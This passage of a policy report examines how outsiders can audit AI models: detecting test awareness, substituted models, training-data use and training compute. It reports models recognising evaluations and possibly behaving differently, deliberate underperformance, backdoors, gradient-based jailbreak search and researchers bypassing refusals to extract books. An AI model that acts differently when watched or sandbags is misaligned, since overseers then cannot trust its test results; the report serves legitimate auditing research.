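All of these methods also assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), written partly by UK AISI staff, tested whether models can tell the two apart. Twelve models were asked to sort 746 records of conversations and computer tasks into tests and real use. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

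Asking a model directly whether it is being tested measures whether it can recognise a test when prompted. The model may not consider that question during a task, and may not behave differently if it does. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, looked for suspicion of testing in the written reasoning of models that had received hazardous instructions. Where that reasoning was visible, models suspected a test in 19% of episodes with a single exchange and 6% of episodes in which they continued to control the robot.

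Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of those in which it did not. If it suspected a test half the time, an evaluator would measure a rate of about 31.5% and underestimate the danger in real use. But the suspicion may not have caused the difference, since the episodes that look most like tests may also be the ones in which the danger is easiest to see. *SayDo* reports that suspecting a test had no systematic effect on outcomes overall. In one episode, a model suspected a test and thought refusing might be correct, but decided it was probably expected to carry out the instruction, and did so. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, also reports that recognising a test and behaving differently in it do not always go together.

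Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. For Opus 4.8, it judged that related tendencies had only modest effects on behaviour but were worth watching. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator took the problem more seriously and declined to assess a frontier model, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would be unreliable. Counting such remarks gives only a minimum for how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

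Models recognise fairness audits especially easily when the applications are identical apart from the names. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models in an open-ended question what such a request had been for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, compared with 2% for disguised audits. The models also ranked the applicants as equal in every undisguised comparison, but they did the same when the applicants differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The ties are therefore little evidence of how the models treat race, although a careless evaluator could take them for perfect fairness. For this reason, the researchers took all their ranking results from the disguised audits.

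More trials can't solve this problem. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, passing three million trials that it recognised can't show that it rarely fails with real users.

### Failing to find an ability

The 3/n bound doesn't help much when an evaluator can't get a model to do something, because the evaluator's attempts are not a random sample of everything a determined person might try. If the problem is poor elicitation, asking another 3,000 similar questions may add almost nothing.

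GAO's investigators kept testing four chatbots for hours after the safeguards first activated. If they had stopped at that point, they might have reported that all four were safe. Even a long series of failed attempts would not have shown whether the models lacked the knowledge or were withholding it, because the output can look the same either way. Li and colleagues also warn that a model may deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities.

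A careful evaluator describes the attempts along with the result, for example by reporting that five chemists spent 40 hours each and got no usable instructions. Others can then assess the attempts and try to improve on them. The result gives some reassurance about people with similar skills, time and tools, but it does not establish the much stronger claim that the model cannot give usable instructions.

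### Is black-box auditing good enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too limited for a rigorous audit. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and professional algorithm auditor, rejected each of their five criticisms in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. The two sides disagree partly about what an audit is for.

Casper and colleagues point out that an outsider can't study the parts of a system separately, explain its behaviour reliably or learn much about how to fix it. O'Neil largely accepts this but doesn't consider it a flaw. In her view, an auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong, and other people should find the cause and fix it. An auditor who is also paid to fix problems has an incentive to find the fixable ones. Her answer is good when an employer wants to know whether its hiring tool treats Black applicants worse.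 The applicants lose just as much whatever the cause inside the model, and Gao and colleagues could measure the gap without explaining it.

Query testing is less convincing when the same model appears in several products. If a chatbot refuses dangerous requests only because of a separate filter, the result does not apply to a version without that filter. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards, so an evaluator who tested only Fable 5 could be badly wrong about Mythos 5.

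The two sides also disagree about how to choose test inputs. Casper and colleagues argue that there are far too many possible inputs to test them all, so evaluators have to guess which ones matter. They may miss jailbreaks, or a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. O'Neil replies that instead of guessing, she uses all the historical data she can get, which lets her see how a system treated actual people.

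Historical data are excellent evidence of harm that has already happened, and they largely avoid the problem of unrealistic questions. But O'Neil gets these data from the companies that use the algorithms, sometimes because a regulator requires it. In this report's terms, that is outside-the-box access, which Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have. Someone with only a customer account can't use her method. An evaluator can also learn little from past records about a new model or an attack that nobody has tried yet.

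Casper and colleagues worry that a system can pass statistical tests of discrimination and still have biased reasoning, especially if its developer knows the tests and adjusts the answers. O'Neil accepts any reasoning as long as the system passes consistently, preferably on a whole set of tests. She is right about a hiring tool that makes thousands of similar decisions, if the real decisions are checked regularly. But Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument about a general chatbot, because it may recognise a test, which makes a consistent pass much weaker evidence. Goyal, Cen and Ho treat data and computing power as separate needs of an audit, so more access would not settle everything either.

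### Costs, bans and legal protection

Large tests take time and money. If a service allows 50 requests a minute, 3,000 trials take an hour and three million take about six weeks. At one cent per request, the larger test would cost $30,000, not including the cost of grading the answers.

Evaluators need fewer queries if they choose them well. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) uses two small stand-in models that fit the answers collected so far, one with as much bias as those answers allow and the other with as little. The paper's program then queries the real model on the texts where the stand-ins disagree most, and repeats this until the two estimates of bias are close.

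This method needed an average of 144 queries to get within 0.02 of the true gap in accuracy between groups on a hate speech detector in which the researchers had planted a bias. Ordinary sampling, balanced between the groups, needed 5,956. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to guess people's occupations from short biographies, the method needed 340 queries and ordinary sampling needed 1,748. The method's advantage on GPT-4.1-mini was much smaller when an error of 0.05 was acceptable, at 148 queries against 212. The method also takes a lot of computing, and its estimated range is less dependable when the stand-ins differ greatly from the real model. Hartmann and colleagues warn that even a narrow range applies only to the measure, the inputs and the moment of the test, and does not show that the system as a whole is fair or safe. Because the method estimates an average difference between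 groups, ruling out a rare failure still takes millions of trials.

Developers can also close an evaluator's account. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* summarizes a 2024 study which found that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Companies often blocked safety research through their terms of service or suspended researchers who reported flaws. The Federation of American Scientists noted that such terms exposed researchers to bans or legal action, although leading companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

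In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk published by FAR.AI, one of the people behind a proposal for legal protection said that researchers without contacts at the big laboratories fear losing their accounts and their chances of a job there. Some developers give selected researchers permission, but the developer then chooses who may look for its mistakes.

Asking a company for permission to test its model can also make the results less reliable, because the company could identify the auditor's questions and give them better answers. Biswas and colleagues assume that a company can't distinguish these questions from those of ordinary users. An evaluator who uses an ordinary account avoids this problem but is more likely to break the terms of service, particularly when testing whether the safeguards hold.

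In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a "safe harbor" to protect people who test models in good faith. The proposal has a legal part, in which developers promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow rules for reporting flaws, and a technical part, in which they promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts. Both are necessary, because researchers who lose their accounts can't finish their tests even if they can't be sued. Stanford HAI wants policymakers to make such protection a priority.

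Computer security offers a precedent for protecting researchers who test AI systems. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, according to CyberScoop. Companies can still ban researchers, however, and research on biased or dangerous answers may not count as security research. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programs that reward people for reporting security flaws, launched a similar framework for AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). Organizations that adopt it clearly authorize researchers to test their systems. If a company has not adopted it, researchers still have to rely on that company's own terms.

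## What outsiders can check about a model's identity, training data and computing power

A bias audit of GPT-5.4-mini helps an employer only if the service it pays for runs GPT-5.4-mini. Customers see only the advertised model name and the answers they receive, and many buy access from a company that did not train the model. The disclosure laws also cover training data and computing power, and ordinary answers reveal even less about those. Outsiders can check some claims about all three, but it is much easier for them to show that a claim is false than to confirm it.

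### Comparing a service with a reference copy

Several companies may rent out access to the same open-weight model. A host can save money by quantizing the model, which means storing its weights less precisely, or by serving a smaller one instead. It may also retrain the model slightly or add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the text as the host's. Any of these changes can affect the answers, and the host may not tell its customers about them.

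A customer who has downloaded a model's weights can't check a host's copy just by asking both copies the same question and comparing the replies. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, switched off the deliberate randomness in two models and sent 100 questions to several hosts and to their own copies. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because the hosts used different chips and software. Asking a model what it is doesn't help much either. In the same experiments, models usually named their family and developer, but gave correct details such as their size less than 5% of the time.

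In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare many answers at once. The evaluator chooses 25 prompts, in this case fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, and has the service continue each one about 10 times, for up to 50 tokens. The evaluator then repeats this with a reference copy, using the same settings.

Next, the evaluator counts the positions where two continuations of the same fragment have the same token. Let *a* be the average count for two continuations from the reference copy, *b* the average for two from the service, and *c* the average for one from each. The distance between the service and the reference copy is *a* + *b* − 2*c*.

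If the service and the reference copy run the same model, all three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. If *a* and *b* are 12 but *c* is only 9, the distance is 6. Chance could produce some distance even between identical models. To find out how much, the evaluator draws two fresh batches from the reference copy, measures the distance between them, and repeats this 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of those distances reach 6, the evaluator concludes that the service differs from the reference.

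In trials with models that Gao and colleagues had quantized or watermarked, this test typically detected the alteration 77.4% of the time. It always detected swaps between model families, and it detected some swaps within the Llama family about three-quarters of the time.

The researchers then tested 31 endpoints, each one model offered by one company. The endpoints came from nine companies that were serving four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven of the endpoints gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

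Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as Llama-3 8B is from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a different company's model. Perplexity may have substituted another model, but its answers were also less varied than those of the reference copy, which could result from a change in the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

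### Honest differences and partial substitution

Most hosts do not publish all their settings, so an evaluator who treats every difference as cheating will accuse honest companies. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports an audit that flagged 78% of swaps to a different underlying model, 8% of small temperature changes, and 61% of switches between low and high reasoning effort on the same model. An evaluator who gets a positive result still has to rule out harmless explanations.

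A host may also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, proposes a test for this that also accounts for legitimate differences in how hosts run a model. The evaluator uses a local copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each answer from the service is. Settings such as temperature tend to make all the answers more or less surprising, so the evaluator first adjusts for that shift. Individual answers from a substitute model should still be unusually surprising after the adjustment. The evaluator counts the answers that are more than three standard deviations above the advertised model's normal level of surprise, and compares that count with what legitimate settings can produce.

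On 26 endpoints that the company classed as honest, the method raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. When one request in ten went to a substitute, the method detected it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But one substitute, the previous release of the same model from the developer's own platform, was much harder to detect. With short answers and fixed settings, the method detected it 42% of the time with 200 requests and 71% with 400. With longer answers and default settings, as an ordinary customer would use, the method never detected it, even with 400 requests. This case might worry a regulator, because an older release can lack the newest safeguards and still produce text similar to its successor's.

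Under the same allowance for honest settings, an adapted version of the 2024 test detected none of the 10% substitutions with 200 requests. This comparison comes from TokenRhythm, which used its own adaptation of the rival method, so independent researchers should repeat it. The result is plausible because changing a tenth of the answers has little effect on a test that averages over all of them.

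### Resellers of closed models

Outsiders cannot run a closed model's weights, but they can check resellers against the developer's official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models in places where the developers do not offer it. The study found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Those papers may therefore describe a different model from the one they name.

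The researchers fingerprinted 24 endpoints from three of the services by sending chosen questions and matching the answers to a library of known models. For 11 of the 24, the fingerprint pointed to a different model from the one advertised. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini, for example, looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. On a test of medical knowledge, all three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 37%, compared with 83.82% for Google's own service.

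At least three of the 11 mismatches look more like careless labelling or fingerprint errors than fraud. In one, the reseller was selling GPT-5-mini, but the fingerprint matched the larger GPT-5. In two others, it matched a newer Gemini model than the one on sale. A reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to make such swaps. In a trial with known answers, the fingerprint wrongly flagged a correctly labelled endpoint 3% of the time and missed 5% of swaps.

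Zhang and colleagues ran the 2024 comparison test in the same trial, and it missed 18.67% of the swaps. A pass also applies only to the questions asked and the days of the test. A weak substitute can nearly match the real model on one test and fall far behind on another. Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.93% on a set of difficult science questions, close to GPT-4o-mini's 44.61%, but only 3.33% on competition mathematics, where GPT-4o-mini scored 14.44%.

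### The developer's own service

Using the official service as a reference doesn't help an outsider who doubts the developer itself. Only Anthropic has the weights of Claude Opus 5, so customers can't compare the answers they get with those from a copy they know is genuine. Cai and colleagues found that the probabilities a model gives to each word are a more sensitive check than its text, but using them to verify a model's identity also requires a copy of the model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) adds that outside auditors usually see only the ordinary user interface, which gives them less access than many proposed tests need.

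Outsiders can instead compare a service's current output with its past output. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token of each reply. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers looked for a lasting shift far outside the usual range. Hourly checks of one endpoint would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the 2024 test.

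Researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Nobody has confirmed the 37. Two hosts said they could not share details, although one of them, Nebius, said it made changes regularly. Two other companies didn't reply.

The method works only where a service returns word probabilities, as 23% of the reachable endpoints on the marketplace OpenRouter did. Anthropic's API didn't provide them in March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues. The method can detect a shift in the probabilities but not its cause. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, quantization and a new system prompt among the changes a deployed model may undergo, and Chauvin and colleagues add that new software or chips can also shift the probabilities. Even if a service has been stable since its release, an outsider can't tell whether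 it launched with the model described in the system card.

### Tested, internal and public versions

The service that customers use may differ from the system card's description in several ways. Some differences are deliberate and disclosed. For example, filters pass some Opus 5 requests to an older model. Anthropic similarly screens every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and an Opus model may answer those that the filters block.

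An identity test that included questions about viruses could therefore detect a second model for a legitimate reason. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, the API labels the replacement model's answers when it makes the switch automatically. Evaluators can exclude those answers, but they have to trust Anthropic that the unlabelled ones came from Fable 5.

Outside evaluators often test a version of a model that the public never gets. SecureBio, which measures how much models know about biology, had access to two pre-release checkpoints of one model. It ran its question tests on the newer one, which scored higher on the virology test than any other model SecureBio had examined. If a customer gave the same questions to the finished product and got a lower score, the customer couldn't tell whether the cause was further training, a filter that blocks virology questions, or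 a lower reasoning setting.

An evaluator with access to a checkpoint could, with the developer's permission, save a few hundred of its ordinary answers and compare them with answers from the public service after release. Outsiders otherwise lack such a reference. A close match would give some reassurance that the evaluator had tested much the same model. However, a small change in training could affect dangerous abilities while barely changing ordinary answers, so the saved answers should also include some from the area of concern.

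Even a perfect match on release day would not last long. UK AISI lists changes after release that call for new tests, such as connecting a model to web search, letting it take in longer texts or fine-tuning it for a specialist field. Customers will notice new features because developers usually advertise them, but may not notice fine-tuning.

Sometimes the institute has no result of its own to compare with the released version. Anthropic declined to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, as Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, citing the Financial Times. Most outsiders can't query that model either, because Anthropic offers it only to vetted users. Models that a company uses only internally are even harder to check, because outsiders have no service to query. An internal model may also be more capable than the public one, as the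 early version that METR received was.

### Was a particular text in the training data?

A novelist who suspects that a developer trained a model on her book can try membership inference, which means guessing from the model's outputs whether a text was in its training set. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, introduced a version that needs only black-box access. They trained a second program to recognise how a model's predictions on its training examples differ from its predictions on new ones. They used it on models built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services, and one of their datasets contained records of hospital stays.

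Tests of whether a language model trained on a particular text rely on the idea that the model should predict text from its training data better than new text. But a model can also predict a novel well because the prose is conventional or because many websites quote the book. To persuade a court, the novelist has to show that her test has a low false-positive rate, meaning that it would seldom point to a model that had not trained on the book.

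Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that outsiders can't establish the test's false positive rate. The direct way would be to train the same model many times without the novel and count how often the test still gave a positive result. The novelist doesn't know what else was in the training data, and could not afford to train a large model even once. She could instead run the test on novels published after training ended, which cannot have been in the training data. But newer novels differ from hers in other ways, such as the events and technology they mention, and the model may predict their text less well for that reason alone.

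Such evidence might fail in court. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that membership tests often give a positive result for examples that resemble the training data but were not in it. They imagine an auditor who tells a jury that a company used sensitive records, only for the company to show that the same test also picks out similar records it never used. They conclude that the tests can identify a group of similar examples that a model has memorised, but can't reliably show which of them were in the training data.

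A writer who plans ahead can get a reliable error rate by planting a canary, a made-up string with no other reason to appear anywhere. Suppose she generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and hides it in the online edition of her book. After the model is released, she measures the probability it assigns to each string. If the model wasn't trained on the book, her string has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first, because only the random choice distinguishes it from the others. Zhang, Das and colleagues consider this kind of proof sound, along with proofs based on watermarks in the text or on the model reproducing its training data. Canaries and watermarks can't help with a book that the developer copied before the writer marked it.

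### Reproducing long passages

A model could not plausibly recite several pages of a novel by coincidence. Even if a passage were so predictable that a model which had never seen it could guess each next word correctly half the time, the chance of getting 50 words in a row would be (1/2)<sup>50</sup>, or about one in 10<sup>15</sup>. Famous quotations and standard legal phrases need more care, because a model could have learned them from any of thousands of places. The evaluator must also confirm that the passage wasn't in the prompt and that the chatbot didn't look it up on the web.

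*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four 2025 models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. The researchers gave each model a short phrase from the beginning of a book and asked it to continue. If the continuation scored at least 0.6 for similarity to the real text, they repeatedly asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request, such as one to continue *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, but the researchers had to get past the other two models' safeguards first. Extraction did not always succeed.

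An evaluator who stopped when the models refused would therefore have got nothing from two of the four. A refusal shows only that the service blocks a request for copyrighted text, not whether the model has memorised the text or trained on it. Developers have a good reason to block such requests, since reciting a novel may infringe copyright, but blocking them also deprives the novelist of the best evidence that the model trained on the book.

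Even when a model doesn't refuse, its failure to reproduce a book is weak evidence that the developer didn't use it, because a model can learn from a text without storing it word for word. The novelist could prove that her book was in the training data by finding its text in the model's output, but she might be unable to prove an equally well-founded suspicion about her less famous second book.

Successfully extracting a book's text from a model also doesn't show how the text got into the training data. The developer may have bought the book, copied it from a pirate site or collected long quotations from reviews. Parts of it may even have come from synthetic training data generated by another model. To determine whether the copying was lawful, a court would need the developer's records.

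The summaries of training data that the EU and California require are even harder to check. Suppose a summary mentions no novels, but the model reproduces a chapter of one. The summary may be incomplete, or the chapter may have come from a large web collection that the summary does mention. A website's absence from a summary proves little in the EU, where most developers need to list only the top 10% of domains by amount of content. An outsider could refute a precise statement such as "we used no novels published after 2000" with one clear extraction. But outsiders can't confirm that a summary is complete this way, because the next text they try might be one the developer left out.

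### Estimating the computing power behind a model

Querying a model reveals almost nothing directly about how much computing power its training used. Outsiders have to estimate it from other information, usually in one of two ways.

Outsiders who know the hardware can estimate the computation used in training by multiplying the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the length of the training run. For example, a hypothetical developer trains a model on 50,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip is rated at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and achieves 40% of that speed. The estimate is 50,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

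Outsiders rarely know any of these numbers exactly. Suppose news reports and satellite photographs suggest between 30,000 and 100,000 chips, which could have run at anywhere from 30% to 50% of their rated speed for 60 to 120 days. The total could then be anywhere from 4.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 5.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, an elevenfold range. The whole range is above the 10<sup>25</sup> operations at which the AI Act presumes a systemic risk, but SB 53's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> falls inside it, so an outsider couldn't say whether that law covered the model.

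The other method uses the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. A model performs about two operations per parameter (one of the numbers in its weights) to process each token, and training takes about four more to work out how the parameters should change. The total is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. In a model that uses only part of its weights for each token, as many large ones do, only the active parameters count. The estimate is easy to calculate when an open-weight developer publishes both figures. It covers only pre-training, so it may be too low for SB 53, which also counts later training.

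Developers of closed models usually publish neither figure. Outsiders have occasionally learned something about a model's size from its word probabilities, and Chauvin and colleagues cite work that recovered one of a model's internal dimensions this way. According to Cai and colleagues, several major providers removed or restricted an API setting after researchers showed that they could adjust it to reconstruct the full set of probabilities.

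### Estimates for the closed models of 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, lists xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model it estimates to be above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Extrapolating from earlier growth, Epoch expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Its data include only announced models whose computing power it can estimate, so a model's absence is no evidence that it falls below the threshold.

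Computing power figures for individual closed models of 2026 are hard to find. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing capacity of each of five large developers, but doesn't break it down by model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's operational AI computing power at about 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. That share includes computing power for research and for answering customers' requests, as well as for training.

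Such totals give an upper limit for a single training run, but the limit is too loose to be useful. A company with a million of the chips in the example could perform about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 90 days, and a run that used about 3% of this capacity would reach 10<sup>26</sup>. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that developers also use a lot of computing power on experiments before they commit to a long run. Outsiders therefore have to guess how much is left for one model.

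Some people guess a model's size from the chips it probably runs on. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reasons that Anthropic's Mythos probably has to fit into the memory of a particular group of Google chips. The commenter suggests about 10 trillion total parameters, with perhaps 800 billion active for each token. This is informed speculation, and it does not include the amount of training text. If the model were trained on 50 trillion tokens, the formula would give 6 × 800 billion × 50 trillion, or 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

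Another participant asks why the active share should be so large, since the open-weight model Kimi K2 uses only about one-thirtieth of its parameters at a time. With that share, Mythos would have about 330 billion active parameters, and the estimate would fall to 10<sup>26</sup>, California's threshold. Assuming 20 trillion or 100 trillion tokens of training text widens the range to between 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 4.8 × 10<sup>26</sup>. On these guesses, the model easily passes the European threshold but may or may not pass California's. A regulator would need to see the developer's training records to find out.

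Outside estimates will be most useful for models so far above a threshold that even a tenfold error wouldn't put them below it. They are least useful when a developer claims to be just below the threshold, which is also when it has the most to gain from a favourable calculation.

| Statement | Best outside test | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A host serves the open-weight model it advertises | Compare many answers with those of a downloaded copy | The answers differ, perhaps only because of settings or quantization | No difference large enough to detect on those prompts at that time |
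| A closed service has not changed since last month | Compare it with its own past, using word probabilities if available | Something changed in the model, its instructions or the machines | No detectable change; the service may never have matched the system card |
| The public version is the one that evaluators tested | Compare it with answers saved from the tested checkpoint | The versions or their safeguards differ | They behave alike on those prompts; a rare or dangerous ability may still differ |
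| A certain book was in the training data | Get the model to reproduce long passages | The text was in the data, from some source | Very little; the model may have used the book without memorising it, or may refuse |
| A summary of training data is complete | Look for a text that the summary rules out | The summary is wrong or incomplete | Only that this search found no omission |
| Training took fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Estimate from chips and time, or from model size and training text | If the whole range is above the threshold, the statement is probably false | If the whole range is below, the statement is probably true, unless the estimate missed some training |

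## What access to the inside of a model adds

In January 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access was too limited for a rigorous audit. As far as the public knew, outside evaluators of closed models could then do little more than query them and read some summary documents. Companies had also lobbied to limit auditors' access. In 2021, when the EU was drafting the AI Act, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code.

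### The case against relying on queries

Casper and colleagues want evaluators to rely less on guesswork when searching for inputs that cause failures. An evaluator who has the model's weights can calculate the gradient, which measures how a small change to each part of a prompt would raise or lower the chance of a harmful answer. A program uses the gradient to pick promising replacement words, tries them, keeps the best and repeats. The prompts it finds often look like gibberish, so human testers would be very unlikely to think of them.

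Evaluators without the weights can gain some of this advantage by developing attacks on an open-weight model and then trying them on the closed one. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way. But if such an attack fails, the closed model may still be vulnerable to one designed for it.

Casper and colleagues also distrust explanations that evaluators get through queries. A bank can ask its language model why it refused a loan, but the model's answer tends not to match how it reached the decision. The bank can instead change one detail of the application and see whether the decision changes, but such tests often fail to identify the real cause. Unreliable explanations matter in the EU, where people harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation.

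The activations may give better evidence. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a chatbot adapts its answers to please users with different politics. With queries alone, the evaluator can only collect conversations and look for flattery. With the activations, the evaluator can train a small program to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no program could do better than chance, the model would have no information about the user's politics to act on. This would be stronger evidence than any number of conversations without flattery, but it is hard to obtain, because a better program might succeed where one has failed. A successful prediction would not prove that the model flatters anyone, since the model may hold the information without using it.

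Retraining can reveal abilities that a model's refusals hide. Developers often teach a model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned the harmful material, and researchers have almost entirely undone such safety training with a small number of harmful examples. An evaluator who can retrain the model can check whether a dangerous ability reappears. This check is most important if other people could also retrain the model, either because the developer publishes the weights or sells retraining as a service, or because someone steals the weights.

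These arguments show convincingly that evaluators with deeper access can find more, but they don't show that every audit needs it. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) treat black-box access as the necessary minimum because it provides concrete evidence about the system under audit. Black-box testing works whatever is inside the system, and evaluators can easily repeat queries. Cen and Alur go too far when they add that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, since a model may recognise a test and behave differently. But a developer's filters and system prompt can change what users get, so even an evaluator with the weights has to test the finished product.

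Three of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, which tests models for developers and so had a professional interest in wider access. Most of the others worked at universities.

### Three levels of access

The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but doesn't specify what is appropriate in each case. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels and match each to a standard that the Code mentions.

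| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Proposed match in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to checkpoints and a helpful-only version, with the raw chain of thought and the option to switch filters off | System prompt, topics included in and excluded from the training data, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Also word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and retraining on the evaluator's own examples | Also detailed test methods and settings used in the product | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
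| AL3 | Also all activations and gradients, full control over retraining, and the filters themselves | Also a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" methods |

They suggest AL1 for a minor update or a low-risk model, AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the results. This is their own reading of the Code, and they warn that following "best practice" may not be enough to comply with it.

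The word probabilities in AL2 can help evaluators estimate the chance of rare failures. Suppose a harmful answer is ten tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.2. The chance of that exact answer is 0.2<sup>10</sup>, or about one in ten million. An evaluator who asks the question 3,000 times will almost certainly never see it, but can calculate its chance from the probabilities. This calculation covers only one wording, so the total chance of a harmful answer may be much higher.

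Time can limit an evaluation as much as access does. The two outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, UK AISI and Apollo Research, had a week at most, about a quarter of the 20 business days that are appropriate for most evaluations under the Code. With one to three weeks, evaluators can run ready-made tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. AL1 therefore exceeds what some developers were giving, even though Charnock and colleagues define "best practice" as what developers generally accept. During a longer test, however, the developer may change the model so much that the results no longer apply to the released version.

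Charnock and colleagues accept that one kind of access can partly make up for another. For instance, seeing word probabilities lets an evaluator who is short of time get more precise results from fewer samples. But they doubt that one kind can fully replace another. For example, a backdoor may be very hard to find through queries, even for an evaluator who has all the training data.

### Measuring the value of access

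Goyal and colleagues tested such trade-offs in November 2026. For each of three auditing tasks, they trained a small program, called a probe, to do the auditor's work. They varied the number of queries, the size of the probe (their measure of the auditor's computing power) and the information the probe received from the model.

That information came from different depths of the model. A neural network processes an input in a series of steps called layers, each passing its activations to the next. Those between the input and the output are called hidden layers. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. Higher levels added the model's raw score or word probabilities, and then the hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

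#### Fairness gaps

In the first task, the probe estimated the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models on synthetic data, each with five inputs and a yes-or-no output, and gave the probe 4 to 100 queries per estimate. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

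This is expected, because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's answers. A regulator that wants to measure bias in a hiring tool would probably gain more from thousands of extra queries than from access to the weights.

#### Falsified answers

In the second task, the auditor asks for the model's response to one input, and a cheating developer secretly returns its response to another. For example, the auditor might submit a job application that the model rejected, and the developer might return the response to a similar application that the model accepted. Goyal and colleagues used 1,500 small models and chose substitute inputs that were hard to detect.

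The measure of success was AUROC, which here is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen false response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

With only the model's answers, the probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.5, regardless of the probe's size or the number of queries. A bare "yes" contains no information about the application that produced it. On average, adding the raw score raised AUROC by 0.08, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, bringing the average to roughly 0.69. Access was therefore essential, but even full access often left the auditor unsure. Using more than about 100 queries per model improved the results little.

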